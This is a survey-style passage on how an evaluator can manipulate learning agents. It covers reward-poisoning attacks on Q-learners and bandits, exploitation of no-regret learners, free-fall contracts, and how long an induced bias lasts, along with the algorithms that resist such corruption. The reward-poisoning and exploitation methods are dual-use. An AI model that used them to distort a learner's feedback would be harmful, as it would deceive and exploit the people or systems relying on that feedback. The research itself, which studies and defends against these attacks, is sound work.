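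### Unsettling the learner without winning

With one audience and Δ = 0.4, no strategy lets the platform keep clips valued above essays. If one did, the value of clips would settle at 0.4/(1 − 0.9) = 4 or lower. But an occasional essay would appear to earn at least 0.6 before clips resumed. Even if clips were worth 4, an essay would therefore be worth at least 0.6 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.2, so essays would overtake clips.

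The platform can still temporarily get the creator to post more clips. Suppose it adds 0.4 to every payment until the values approach 14 for essays and 13 for clips. It then subtracts 0.4 from essay payments while still adding 0.4 to clip payments. The creator mostly posts essays, so their value falls quickly, while the value of clips stays close to 13 because the creator rarely tries one. With α = 0.1, the value of essays drops below that of clips after about 14 posts. The creator then alternates between the two as both values fall. At first, nearly half of all posts are clips, but that share shrinks as the values approach 6, where essays again have the higher value. The platform can then repeat the process.

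This strategy depends on timing, which a consistent falsifier cannot use. It works because the learner is late to update the values of actions it rarely takes, so those values still reflect an earlier period when the evaluator gave higher rewards.

### When tracking the learner saves time

Tracking can also help an attacker reach its target sooner. In the row of five positions that Zhang and colleagues use, the attacker wants the learner to bump into the wall at the left end but to move right everywhere else. A learner that already moves right elsewhere reaches the left end only through a run of exploratory moves. If it makes a random move 10 percent of the time, it goes left with probability 0.05 and right with probability 0.95. Each position added to the row therefore makes the journey about 19 times as long.

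An attacker using a fixed rule has to wait for these chance visits. With a learner-tracking rule, the attacker can first lead the learner to the far end, establish the target behaviour there and then change the learner's behaviour at positions nearer the start. Zhang and colleagues prove that the time this takes grows only polynomially with the number of states in grid-like environments, if the attacker has few target states. For fixed rules, they prove an exponential upper bound and show that the learner in the row needs exponentially long to visit every position. They do not prove that every fixed rule is slow in every environment.

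The faster attack needs larger distortions. A distortion δ changes a value by only αδ in one update, so reversing a gap g in a single update takes a distortion of about g/α. Zhang and colleagues assume that the limit Δ is high enough never to restrict the attack. Their time bound contains the factor (number of actions/ε)^k, where ε is the exploration rate and k is the number of target states. With two actions and ε = 0.1, each additional target state multiplies this factor by 20.

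In experiments on the row of five positions, Zhang and colleagues counted how many of 100,000 rounds had learner values that did not yet produce the target policy. In this environment, Δ₁ and Δ₂ are both 0.0069, and Δ₃ is 0.132.

| Attack | Limit on each distortion | Rounds off target |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, designed by hand | 0.2 | 9,430 |
| Learner-tracking rule, designed by hand | 1 | About 30 |
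| The same rule improved by deep reinforcement learning | 1 | 13 |

The attacks in the table face different limits, but larger distortions alone do not explain the difference in speed, because the best fixed rules the researchers found were slow even at a limit of 1. At a limit of 0.1, both kinds of attack still succeeded, even though that limit is below Δ₃, but learner-tracking rules did no better than fixed ones. In this environment, tracking saved a lot of time only when the attacker could make distortions large compared with the usual reward of −0.1 for a move.

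Zhang and colleagues also varied the length of the row from 3 to 12 positions, with a limit of 2. The time off target grew exponentially with length under the best fixed rules they found, but only linearly under the tracking rules. On a grid of 100 squares with a longer list of target states, the hand-designed tracking rule took about 1,000 steps and the improved version about 500. Deep reinforcement learning that didn't start from the hand-designed rule never achieved all the target actions.

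These learners were unusually easy to redirect because they used a constant step size of 0.9, so each new reward almost replaced the old estimate. With a step size of 0.1, the attacker would need nine times the distortion to produce the same change in one update. The band theorem also doesn't cover constant step sizes.

### Small totals

An evaluator may face a limit on the total distortion, C, instead of on each change. In bandit problems, where actions do not lead to new states, an evaluator can steer the learner with very little total distortion. Jun and colleagues (2018) and Liu and Shroff (2019) designed such attacks on standard algorithms. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, explain why so little is needed. The attacker makes the best action look worse than an inferior one, and it has to distort the reward only when the learner takes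 the best action, which a good learner soon stops doing because that action looks bad.

Suppose essays earn 0.8 on average and clips 0.5, and the platform subtracts 0.4 from every essay payment, so essays appear to earn only 0.4. Many standard algorithms choose the worse-looking action a number of times that grows only logarithmically with the number of days. If the creator tries essays 100 ln T times in T days, that makes about 1,400 essays in a million days. The platform's total distortion is about 550, or less than 0.001 per day on average, while the creator loses about 300,000.

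Each distortion still has to be large. A platform that alters only essay payments has to subtract more than the gap of 0.3, and one that alters both kinds has to change each by more than 0.15. A limit on total distortion is therefore poor protection if the attacker can save its distortions for the few occasions that matter.

More generally, an attacker needs total distortion only on the order of the regret the learner would have had without the attack. A learner with low regret rarely revisits actions that seem inferior, so the attacker rarely has to distort rewards to keep them looking inferior.

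For problems with several states, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues study an attacker that does not know the environment and has to estimate it while attacking. They show that a total distortion of order T^(3/4) over T episodes can be enough to steer one class of learner, provided the attacker establishes in an opening phase of about √T episodes that it can make its target look best. If it cannot establish this, it may still be able to reach the target by another method.

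The test for telling vulnerable environments from resistant ones does not guarantee safety in practice. On 100 learned linear models of each type for three control tasks, the attacks succeeded in 97 to 100 percent of the environments classed as vulnerable, but also in 7 to 12 percent of those classed as resistant.

### Learners that allow for distortion

A learner can protect itself by allowing for distortion in its average rewards. After N tries of an action, a total distortion of C can shift the action's average reward by at most C/N. Wang, Zuo and colleagues analyse an algorithm that adds this amount to its ordinary margin for random error, and drops an action only if it looks worse than the best by more than the combined margins. If C is 50, the extra margin is 0.5 after 100 tries and 0.05 after 1,000. The learner therefore keeps trying essays for longer when their payments look poor.

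With K actions, the extra regret is at most of order KC. No algorithm can do better in general, because for every algorithm, some attack with budget C causes regret of that order. Regret here is measured using the true rewards. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) notes that one could instead count the distortions as part of the reward, and that this changes the regret by at most order C. So when the total distortion is small, it matters little whether the feedback misreports a payoff or changes it.

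These guarantees protect against an attacker who interferes only occasionally. If the platform distorts every payment by a fixed amount, C grows in proportion to the number of posts. The bound on regret then grows just as fast, so it no longer gives a useful guarantee.

The algorithm also has to know C, or at least an upper limit on it. When C is unknown, an algorithm by Wang, Zuo and colleagues achieves regret of order √(KT) + KC², up to logarithmic factors. Because C is squared, a total distortion of order √T can be enough to make this algorithm incur a loss on a fixed share of all rounds. In a million rounds, √T is 1,000, or 0.001 per round. A learner could in principle weaken the dependence on C by accepting more regret when nobody interferes, but if its regret without an attack grows as T^(2/3), the dependence can at best improve from C² to C^1.5.

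### Why it matters that the evaluator sees the action first

Earlier algorithms did better against unknown budgets because they faced a weaker attacker. In the model that Lykouris and colleagues introduced in 2018, the attacker must choose a distortion for every action before the learner draws an action. Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, call this weak corruption. They use the term strong corruption when the attacker sees the learner's action before choosing the distortion.

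Choosing actions at random protects the learner against a weak attacker. If the learner picks among ten actions with equal probability, a distortion aimed at one of them takes effect only a tenth of the time but uses up budget every time. A strong attacker waits until the learner takes the targeted action, so all of its budget has an effect. Wang, Zuo and colleagues conclude that a strong attacker can do K times as much damage with the same known budget. They quote one earlier bound for weak attackers both with and without a factor of K, so their result for unknown budgets is clearer evidence of the difference. Even if the learner does not know the budget, a weak attacker needs a budget proportional to T to cause a loss on a fixed share of rounds, whereas a strong attacker may need only √T.

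Di and Gu identify another weakness in algorithms that choose at random. These algorithms often divide each reward by the probability of the action that produced it, so that rare actions count fully in their estimates. If an algorithm takes an action 1 percent of the time, it multiplies that action's reward by 100. A weak attacker gains nothing from this on average, because the algorithm usually takes a different action from the one whose reward the attacker distorted. A strong attacker can wait for the rare action before spending its budget, so each unit of distortion shifts the estimate by 100.

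A new algorithm from an October 2026 preprint limits this effect by tying each observation's influence to a measure of uncertainty that stays bounded for rare actions. It applies when actions have d features and the true rewards may also change adversarially. Up to logarithmic factors, its regret is at most of order √(dT log K) + dC, which matches the best known rate without distortion plus the extra regret that a strong attacker makes unavoidable. The best previous bound had a leading term of order √(d³T). The algorithm must be given C, and its extension to infinitely many actions takes too much computation to be practical.

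The platform is a strong attacker in this sense, so the creator cannot rely on random choice alone to blunt its influence.

### Q-learning when some rewards are false

For problems with several states, Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, let the attacker distort rewards by any amount but limit how often it can do so. In each round, the learner receives a reward chosen by the attacker with probability ε, which is below one half, and the true reward otherwise (ε here is unrelated to exploration).

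One enormous false reward can throw off a value learned by ordinary Q-learning. Maity and Mitra's algorithm keeps all past rewards for each action in each state, discards extreme ones and averages the rest. It also rejects an average that falls outside a plausible range. The lasting error in the learned values is at most of order σ√ε/(1 − γ), where σ is the spread of the true rewards, multiplied by a factor that grows if the learner rarely takes some actions. This bound does not depend on the size of the false rewards.

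No algorithm can remove the √ε term when rewards are noisy. Suppose an action gives a reward of 10 once in a hundred tries and 0 otherwise. Its true average is 0.1 and its standard deviation is about 1. If ε is 0.01, an attacker can produce the same pattern for an action whose true reward is always 0, so the learner cannot tell whether the rewards of 10 are real. This leaves it with an uncertainty of 0.1 about the action's average, which is √0.01 times the standard deviation. If true rewards have no noise, the learner can take the median of an action's observed rewards. In the long run, more than half of them will be true, and the true ones are all identical, so the median recovers the correct value.

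*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) uses a similar model for learners that adapt from a record of their recent interactions.

 In that 2025 paper, the attacker may also consult the learner's past interactions before choosing a false reward.

Maity and Mitra's guarantee depends on the coin. If the attacker could choose which rounds to falsify, it could target a rare action. If the learner takes an action 1 percent of the time, the attacker could replace every reward for that action by falsifying only 1 percent of all rewards, and neither trimming nor the median would help.

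## Which kinds of learner can be exploited, and which resist?

What an evaluator can achieve also depends on how the learner learns. Most research on this comes from game theory, where the strategic party can influence the learner's feedback only through its moves in a game with fixed payoffs. It usually moves before the learner or at the same time, and some of the results change when it moves last, as an evaluator does.

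### Q-learners

In the games that Arslantas and colleagues study, both sides move at the same time. A Q-learner's next action depends only on its current learned values, and its next values depend only on the current ones and both sides' actions. The current values are therefore all the strategic player needs to know about the learner, however long they have been playing. The strategic player can treat these values as the state of a control problem, as an autopilot treats an aircraft's position and speed, and choose moves that maximise its own discounted payoff. If it is the only strategic player, some fixed rule for choosing moves from the learned values is optimal.

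Learned values vary continuously, so Arslantas and colleagues round them to a grid and solve the resulting simpler problem. They prove a bound on the rounding error, but it is too loose to be useful at their own settings. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and 100 grid steps per learned value, the bound is about 177, while the largest possible discounted total payoff is 5. The evidence that the method works comes from their experiments.

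In one experiment, two Q-learners play the prisoner's dilemma and cooperate 95 percent of the time, although defecting always gives a higher payoff. When a strategic player replaces one of them, cooperation falls to 60 percent because the strategic player gets the learner to cooperate while it defects. The strategic player's payoff rises from 0.1041 to 0.2051. This mostly reflects the opening of the game, since the discount factor of 0.8 gives the first ten rounds 89 percent of the payoff's weight. In a random zero-sum game with four actions per player, the strategic player's payoff rises from 0.4465 to 0.5340.

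Learners can also benefit from playing with a strategic player. In a game with two learners whose aims match the strategic player's, everyone's average payoff rises from 0.1593 to 0.2396. When their aims conflict, each learner's payoff falls from 0.1470 to 0.0810. In another game, two players with opposite aims face one learner. The learner earns 0.4280 if all three use Q-learning, 0.4875 if one opponent becomes strategic and 0.4854 if both do. The learner therefore gains about as much from one strategic opponent as from two, although Arslantas and colleagues suggest that it benefits from competition between strategic players.

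### Learners with low regret

A no-regret learner's average regret goes to zero whatever the other player does. Q-learning does not guarantee this. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) study how much a strategic player can earn against a no-regret learner when both move at the same time. They compare this with the Stackelberg value, V, which is the most the player could earn by announcing a fixed mix of moves and letting the learner choose its best reply.

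A strategic player can earn almost V per round against any no-regret learner if the learner has no action that some mix of its other actions always equals or beats. The player slightly adjusts its own optimal mix of actions so that the reply it wants becomes strictly the learner's best. Any other reply then earns the learner less by at least a fixed amount, so a no-regret learner can choose one in only a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero.

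*Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) shows that a strategic player needs exponentially many rounds to come close to V against some no-regret algorithms.

Whether the player can earn more than V depends on the kind of no-regret learner it faces. Many common algorithms are mean-based, meaning they rarely choose an action whose total payoff so far is clearly below the best total. These totals cover all past rounds, even those in which the learner took a different action. A Q-learner, by contrast, estimates an action's value only from the rounds in which it took that action.

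Other algorithms guarantee low swap regret. Ordinary regret compares the learner's payoff with what it would have earned by taking one action throughout. Swap regret measures, for each action the learner took, how much more it would have earned by always taking another action in its place. A learner can have no ordinary regret but high swap regret.

Deng and colleagues prove that the strategic player cannot earn more than V per round in the long run if the learner has low swap regret. The same limit holds for any no-regret learner if it has only two actions, or if its payoff and the strategic player's always add up to the same total. They then give a game with three actions in which the strategic player earns more than V against any mean-based learner. In the version below, the strategic player picks a row, the learner picks a column, and the strategic player's payoff is listed first.

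| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The strategic player wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, but no fixed mix of its actions makes this profitable. If it plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers Middle. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, it earns 0 or less on average when the learner plays Right. So V is 0.

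Suppose instead that it plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, against a learner that always picks the action with the highest total.

| After round | Total for Left | Total for Middle | Total for Right | What the learner does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | −500 | 0 | Keeps playing Left |
| 505 | 0 | −495 | 0 | Switches to Right |
| 1,000 | −495 | 0 | 0 | The game ends |

The strategic player earns 2 in each of the last 495 rounds, or 0.99 per round over the whole game. The learner's own payoffs add up to 0. No single action played in every round would have earned it more, so it has no regret. But Middle would have earned it 1 in each of the 495 rounds in which it played Right, so its swap regret is 495. The learner misses Middle's improvement because Middle did badly in the first half.

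Low swap regret is also necessary for full protection. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that for any algorithm without it, there is a game in which a strategic player can keep earning more than V.

Finding the best plan against a mean-based learner is again a control problem, whose state consists of the differences between the learner's totals. Deng and colleagues left open how to solve it in general.

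### Generous pay followed by none

In *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024) solve the problem for an important special case. An employer announces how much it will pay for a success, and a worker then chooses how hard to try. The employer sees only whether the work succeeded and, if it did, pays the announced amount. A success is worth 1 to the employer.

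| Effort | Cost to the worker | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Full | 1/2 | 1 |

If the employer always offers the same pay, the most it can earn is 1/3 per round, or 400 over 1,200 rounds. It can earn this by offering either 1/3 for half effort or 2/3 for full effort.

Suppose the worker is mean-based and the employer pays slightly more than 2/3 for the first 600 rounds and nothing for the next 600. The worker makes a full effort while it is paid. By round 600, full and half effort each have a total of about 100, although the worker has hardly tried half effort. Once pay stops, each round lowers the total for full effort by 1/2 and the total for half effort by only 1/6, so the worker switches to half effort, whose total doesn't reach 0 until round 1,200. The employer earns 200 in the first 600 rounds and 300 in the next 600, a quarter more than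 with constant pay, while the worker gains about 100 and then loses it.

Guruganesh and colleagues call this a free-fall contract. They prove that such a contract is optimal against mean-based workers when the employer pays a share of the value produced and can only vary that share over time. If the employer can change the terms in more complicated ways, it can sometimes do better. Against a worker with low swap regret, keeping the terms constant remains the best policy.

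A worker can do better with a simple mean-based algorithm than with one that has low swap regret. In some contract problems, both the employer and the worker earn more under the employer's optimal free-fall contract than under the best constant one, and the factor by which they gain can be arbitrarily large.

The employer has to know when the relationship will end. If the 1,200-round plan stops at round 600, the employer has gained nothing over constant pay. If work can continue to round 2,400, the employer has to either start paying again or accept no effort for the second 1,200 rounds, which would reduce its average to 0.21 per round. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that if the end could come at any time between round T and a large enough multiple of T, no plan can guarantee even 1 percent more than constant pay for every possible end date. For any given multiple, the employer can still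 guarantee some gain, but it may be tiny.

A greedy Q-learner with a step size of 1/n can do even worse than a mean-based worker. Suppose it has tried half effort only a few times and has settled on full effort. The employer pays slightly more than 2/3 for 900 rounds and then nothing for 300. The average payoff from full effort is 1/6 when the pay stops, and it takes all 300 unpaid rounds to fall to 0. Any switch to half effort is brief, because a few unpaid tries are enough to lower an average based on so few rounds. The employer earns 300 in each phase, or 600 in total. The worker's net payoff is 0, although half effort throughout would have earned it 100.

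### What seeing the action adds

An evaluator doesn't need a timetable in either example, because it sees the action before it responds. In the game above, it could play Bottom after Left or Right, and Top after Middle. Right would then give the learner 0, and the other two actions would give it −1. The learner would settle on Right, and the evaluator would get 2 per round. An employer that saw the worker's effort could pay slightly more than 1/2 for full effort and nothing otherwise, and earn almost 1/2 per round.

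| Example | Best fixed rule without seeing the action | Timetable against a mean-based learner | Best fixed rule after seeing the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-action game | 0 per round | About 1 | 2 |
| Contract | 1/3 per round | 5/12 | About 1/2 |

Low swap regret doesn't protect the learner here, because Right and full effort are the learner's best replies to these rules. Low swap regret prevents a strategic party from profiting from the learner's slowness to adjust, but not from profiting by moving last.

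Deng and colleagues' theorems still apply if we treat each complete rule, such as "harsh after an essay, generous after a clip", as a single move. The creator who only decides whether to post has two actions, so a platform facing a no-regret creator cannot beat its best fixed rule. Staying away always gives the creator 0.7 a day, so a no-regret creator must average at least that much in the long run. The platform can then get at most 2 a day.

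Even when the creator has three actions (essays, clips and staying away), the platform cannot beat a fixed rule. With the sponsor's extra 6 for each clip, the platform earns at most 8 a day while the creator averages 0.7. The platform can earn almost that much by always scoring essays harshly and mixing neutral and generous scores for clips.

### Noise does not protect a learner

In a zero-sum game, the learner loses whatever the strategic player gains. The player's total gain above the value of the game therefore cannot exceed the learner's regret. Against a no-regret learner, this gain, averaged over rounds, goes to zero, although the total can still grow.

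A penalty shoot-out shows how a learner can be exploited. Suppose the kicker gains 1 for a goal and loses 1 for a save, and the goalkeeper chooses sides by softmax on the total payoff each side would have earned so far, with a learning rate of 0.1. When the totals are equal, the goalkeeper is equally likely to dive left or right, so a kick to the left earns 0 on average. After that kick, the goalkeeper has a 55 percent chance of diving left. The kicker then shoots right, which earns 0.10 on average and makes the totals equal again. By alternating left and right, the kicker earns about 50 on average over 1,000 kicks.

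Earlier analyses of such strategies assumed that the learner sees exact payoffs and keeps a constant learning rate. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) studies learners with noisy payoff totals and shrinking learning rates. The strategic player moves at the same time as the learner and never sees the noise. If it repeats one fixed mix of moves, its total gain stays bounded under fairly general conditions.

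Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that two active methods still work. In the first, the player estimates the learner's long-run average response and shifts its play slightly to exploit it. The player must know the learner's algorithm and the noise, and the method works only if some strategy beats that average response. In the second, the player alternates its play, as in the penalty example, which works only if the learner keeps reacting to small changes. If the learning rate shrinks like 1/√t, each method can gain on the order of √T over T rounds. For a million rounds, √T is 1,000, or 0.001 per round.

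Even with noise, the learner can still be exploited, although it loses very little per round. But a kicker who could see the goalkeeper dive before shooting would score every time, whatever algorithm the goalkeeper used.

### Learners who receive messages

In *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (Chen and Lin, 2023), the strategic party chooses a messaging rule and sends its message before the learner acts. The main example is a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as often as possible, although only 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor's best rule is to call every guilty defendant guilty, along with three in seven innocent ones. Half of the defendants the prosecutor calls guilty are then actually guilty, so the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting them. If the judge convicts them all, the conviction rate is 60 percent.

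A judge who makes small errors might acquit instead. The prosecutor can prevent this by accusing slightly fewer innocent people. If 55 percent of those accused are guilty, the judge clearly prefers to convict them, and the conviction rate is still 54.5 percent. Chen and Lin show that, with this kind of adjustment, a sender can do almost as well against a learning receiver as against a perfectly rational one. This works only if each of the receiver's actions is the single best choice in some state of the world.

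The sender gains little from a receiver who makes only small errors, even if all of them favour the sender. But Chen and Lin also find a case in which a sender does much better against a learner than against a rational receiver.

### Is a Bayesian harder to hold?

A Bayesian learner assigns probabilities to the rules the evaluator might be using, updates them as it sees scores, and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. In *The Mechanism of Manipulation*, Fathi claims that an evaluator can keep a Q-learner at the value of its outside option even if payoffs change slightly, but cannot do this to a Bayesian with correct priors. When two actions have exactly the same expected payoff, the smallest change in payoffs decides which one the Bayesian takes. Fathi concludes that the certainty trap depends on how the learner learns and is not an ordinary equilibrium.

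Suppose the platform's average score falls from 0.7, where posting and not posting are equally good, to 0.699. A Bayesian creator who knows this stops posting, while a softmax Q-learner with τ = 0.1 still posts on 49.75 percent of days, down from 50. But a greedy Q-learner also stops, and scores set by a fair coin eventually make it stop even if the average stays at 0.7. A Bayesian who chose by softmax would post as often as the softmax Q-learner. The first two creators therefore differ because of how they choose at a near tie, not how they learn.

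The platform can also easily remedy this by giving the Bayesian slightly more than the outside option, a familiar approach in contract theory. If it scores 52 percent of posts generously and the rest neutrally, the average is 0.71. The Bayesian then posts every day and keeps posting if payoffs shift by less than 0.01. The platform earns 1.93 a day, only 3 percent less than it would earn if the Bayesian posted every day at exactly 0.7. It can earn at most 1.04 from a softmax creator with τ = 0.1, so it does much better against the Bayesian even though it cannot hold the Bayesian at an exact tie.

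The other studies in this section also avoid exact indifference. Deng and colleagues adjust the commitment to make the desired reply strictly best, Guruganesh and colleagues pay slightly more than 2/3, and Chen and Lin's prosecutor accuses slightly fewer innocent people. An evaluator loses almost nothing by doing this, even if Fathi's theorem is right about exact indifference.

The remedy fails if the evaluator can't offer the learner more than its outside option. If the generous score gave a payoff of 0.7 instead of 1, the platform could only match the outside option, and any drop in payoffs would make a Bayesian learner leave. Chen and Lin give a similar example, in which the receiver never strictly prefers the action the sender wants. The sender gets 1/2 if the receiver breaks ties in the sender's favour and 0 otherwise.

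The remedy also costs more if the evaluator doesn't know the exact value of the outside option. If that option could be worth as much as 0.8, the platform has to offer more than 0.8 to be sure of keeping the creator, and the platform's earnings fall to about 1.33 per post.

A more important difference between the two types is that a Bayesian has to believe the platform will follow its rule. After each post, the platform would earn 5 that day from a harsh score and nothing from a generous one. A Q-learner responds only to the scores it has received, but a Bayesian considers the platform's temptation to score harshly. Suppose the creator can see the coin that decides each score and would leave forever if the platform ignored it. Then the platform has reason to follow the coin if it values tomorrow's earnings at 72 percent of today's or more. If the coin is private, the platform can pass off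 a neutral score as bad luck and earn 4. The creator can detect this only by tracking the average score over many posts.

Fathi's Bayesian has correct priors, but a Bayesian who starts out uncertain can get stuck much as a greedy Q-learner does. *Some People Never Learn, Rationally* (Loertscher and McLennan, 2012) gives conditions under which a Bayesian may settle on an action that reveals nothing, and so stop learning. For a creator, staying away is such an action. Suppose the creator thinks the platform's average score is either 0.9 or 0.4. A creator who cares only about today's payoff posts while the higher average seems more than 60 percent likely. A few unlucky scores can push the probability below this, and the creator then stays away and sees no more scores. A creator who cares about the future would post for somewhat longer to learn.

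### Learners that can ask

A learner that doesn't know how the evaluator will score its action could ask. *The Bateson Game* penalizes asking, but this stops the learner only when the penalty exceeds the value of the answer, which isn't always the case.

Suppose the platform tosses a fair coin each morning to decide whether that day's scores will be neutral or generous, and truthfully tells the creator which if asked. Without asking, the creator averages 0.7 whether or not it posts. If it asks, it can post only on generous days, earning 1 on half the days and 0.7 on the rest, for an average of 0.85. Asking raises the average by 0.15, so a Bayesian who understands this asks as long as the penalty for asking is smaller than that.

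If the platform chooses the score only after seeing the post, it doesn't have to follow any answer it gave the learner beforehand. A Bayesian learner that knows this sees no value in the answer, so even a small penalty for asking stops it from asking.

A Q-learner's threshold depends on how it records the results. If it treats "ask, then act on the answer" as a single action, that action's learned value approaches 0.85 minus the penalty. A greedy learner that keeps trying its options then has the same long-run threshold as the Bayesian, 0.15. But if the Q-learner records the penalty under asking and the score under posting, asking appears to bring only losses, so even a tiny penalty teaches it not to ask, although the answer is valuable.

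The two types also differ in how quickly they stop asking. Suppose the answer has become worthless, so that a creator who asks and then stays away gets 0.7 minus the penalty. A Bayesian who knows this stops at once. A greedy Q-learner that values asking at 0.8 from past experience stops only after it has received the penalty, and with α = 0.1, the number of times it asks depends on the size of the penalty.

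| Penalty for asking | Times the Q-learner asks before it stops |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 23 |
| 0.05 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| More than 0.9 | 1 |

A slower learner takes more persuading. With α = 0.01, a single penalty has to exceed 9.9 to stop it.

A softmax learner has no threshold penalty above which it stops asking questions. A larger penalty only makes them rarer. With a temperature of τ = 0.1 and a penalty of 0.05, the learner ends up asking 61 percent as often as it stays away without asking.

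## Does the influence last after the evaluator stops?

Fathi's convergence theorem in *The Mechanism of Manipulation* shows that an evaluator can hold a learned value in place by applying the same rule forever, but not that the value stays there after the evaluator stops. Honest feedback is also a fixed rule, so by the same mathematics, the value should move to the honest average if the learner keeps trying the action and its remaining step sizes add up to infinity. The influence can outlast the evaluator only if this recovery is very slow or one of those conditions fails.

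Suppose again that the audience pays the creator and the platform only reports the payments. Each post earns exactly 0.7, the same as staying away. The platform has misstated every payment by 0.3, so the creator has learned to value posting at 1 if the platform overstated the payments, or at 0.4 if it understated them. The platform then starts reporting honestly.

### How fast a bias fades

With a constant step size α, each honest report removes a fraction α of the remaining bias, so n honest reports reduce a bias of 0.3 to 0.3(1 − α)^n. For α = 0.1, the bias falls below 0.03 after 22 honest reports. Once the creator has learned the false figure, recovery takes the same number of reports whether the platform misreported for a year or for ten.

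When a creator averages all reports, a longer run of false reports takes proportionally longer to correct. After M false reports and N honest ones, the remaining bias is 0.3M/(M + N), which equals 0.03 when N = 9M. Reducing the bias to that level takes 900 honest reports after 100 false ones, and 90,000 after 10,000.

Both results follow from the differential equation for the average movement. When steps are small, a bias shrinks to a tenth of its size once the step sizes used since the platform stopped add up to about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. A creator with a step size of 1/√n falls between the two cases and needs about 230 honest reports to reduce the bias by that much after 10,000 false ones.

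If the remaining step sizes have a finite sum, the learner never fully removes the bias, just as it would never fully correct a wrong starting value. A learner that no longer updates, such as a reward model frozen after training, keeps all of the bias.

### Why low values last longer than high ones

The creator receives an honest report only after posting, so a creator who undervalues posting posts less and receives fewer honest reports. A softmax creator with τ = 0.1 posts on 95 percent of days when the learned value is 1, but on 4.7 percent, or about once in 21 days, when it is 0.4. The table shows the average number of days needed to reduce the bias from 0.3 to 0.03.

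| Creator | Honest posts needed | Days if posting is overvalued | Days if posting is undervalued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, α = 0.1 | 22 | 22 | Never corrected |
| Softmax, α = 0.1 | 22 | 30 | 129 |
| Greedy, averages all reports (100 false) | 900 | 900 | Never corrected |
| Softmax, averages all reports (100 false) | 900 | About 1,370 | About 3,320 |

This creator loses nothing by not posting, because posting and not posting are equally good. If the audience instead gave a reward of 0.9 per post, a greedy creator with a learned value of 0.4 would never post and would lose 0.2 a day indefinitely. A softmax creator with α = 0.1 would need nine posts, spread over about 65 days, to raise its learned value of posting above the outside option.

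An evaluator that wants a lasting effect should therefore make the learner undervalue an action. A few harsh scores can make a greedy creator stop writing essays permanently, but if the creator overvalues an action, its preference for that action fades once the evaluator stops rewarding it.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this asymmetry the "hot stove effect". The name comes from Mark Twain's remark about a cat that sits on a hot stove lid once and then avoids cold ones too. They use the effect to explain why people and organisations can seem averse to risk and change. Learners repeat what has worked, so they gather little further information about anything that began badly.

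Greedy learners can abandon a good option after bad luck at the start, even when no one is manipulating them. An evaluator can deliberately produce the same bad start.

Denrell proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains even when learners take smaller samples of options they think are inferior, rather than abandoning them completely. For example, suppose honest payments are 0.4 or 1 with equal probability, and many creators each make one post. Those who earn 1 make nine more posts, while those who earn 0.4 make one more. The first group's expected average is then 0.73 and the second group's is 0.55. Across all creators the expected average is 0.64, although the true average is 0.7.

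Denrell also shows that most Bayesian learners underestimate the value of an option. If their priors are correct, their errors still average zero, so a minority must overestimate by larger amounts. He and his co-authors have since applied the idea to impressions of other people, social influence and illusory correlations, in papers listed on his page *Hot Stove Effect*.

Information about actions the learner didn't take removes the asymmetry. A creator who can see what other people's essays earn can correct a low estimate without writing an essay. The mean-based learners that Deng and colleagues studied have this information, but they weight old and new rounds equally, so they still need nine times as long as the manipulation lasted to reduce its effect to a tenth.

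### When honest feedback has several resting points

A learner can keep sampling every option and still not recover if the average feedback depends on its own choices. In one version of Jehiel and Satpathy's wine example, each wine is worth 0 when it is the only one on offer. Someone who spoils a sensitive diner's first few glasses of Bordeaux may then cause the diner to settle on Chianti. The diner still drinks Bordeaux regularly, but nearly always in restaurants that offer nothing else, and these unspoiled glasses confirm the diner's low estimate of it.

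Mathematicians often study such self-reinforcement with urns. Pemantle's *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* opens with Pólya's urn, which starts with one red ball and one black ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The share of red balls settles to a random limit, which is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. Economists call this "lock-in".

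Forcing draws from Pólya's urn has a larger effect early than late. If a manipulator makes the first eight draws red, the urn contains nine red balls and one black one, and the expected long-run share of red is 90 percent. If the manipulator waits until there are 500 balls of each colour, eight forced red draws raise the expected share to only 50.4 percent. Each new ball changes the share less than the one before, so later draws do little to undo the effect of early forced draws.

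Friedman's urn also adds some balls of the opposite colour at each draw, which is enough to remove any lasting effect. The share of red returns to one half with probability 1, even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and only one of the other. But the recovery can be very slow. In this example, an imbalance in the shares shrinks on average in proportion to n^(−2/1001) after n draws, so the number of draws must grow by a factor of about 10^500 for the imbalance to shrink tenfold. A proof that influence eventually disappears may therefore not help the learner in practice.

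Pemantle also describes an urn with several resting points. Someone draws three balls, returning each before drawing the next, and then adds a ball of the majority colour. If the share of red is x, the chance of adding a red ball is 3x² − 2x³. This is greater than x when x is between one half and 1, and less than x when x is between 0 and one half, so the share tends to move away from one half and towards 0 or 1. If a manipulator pushes the share of red from 45 to 55 percent and then leaves, it tends to keep rising instead of falling.

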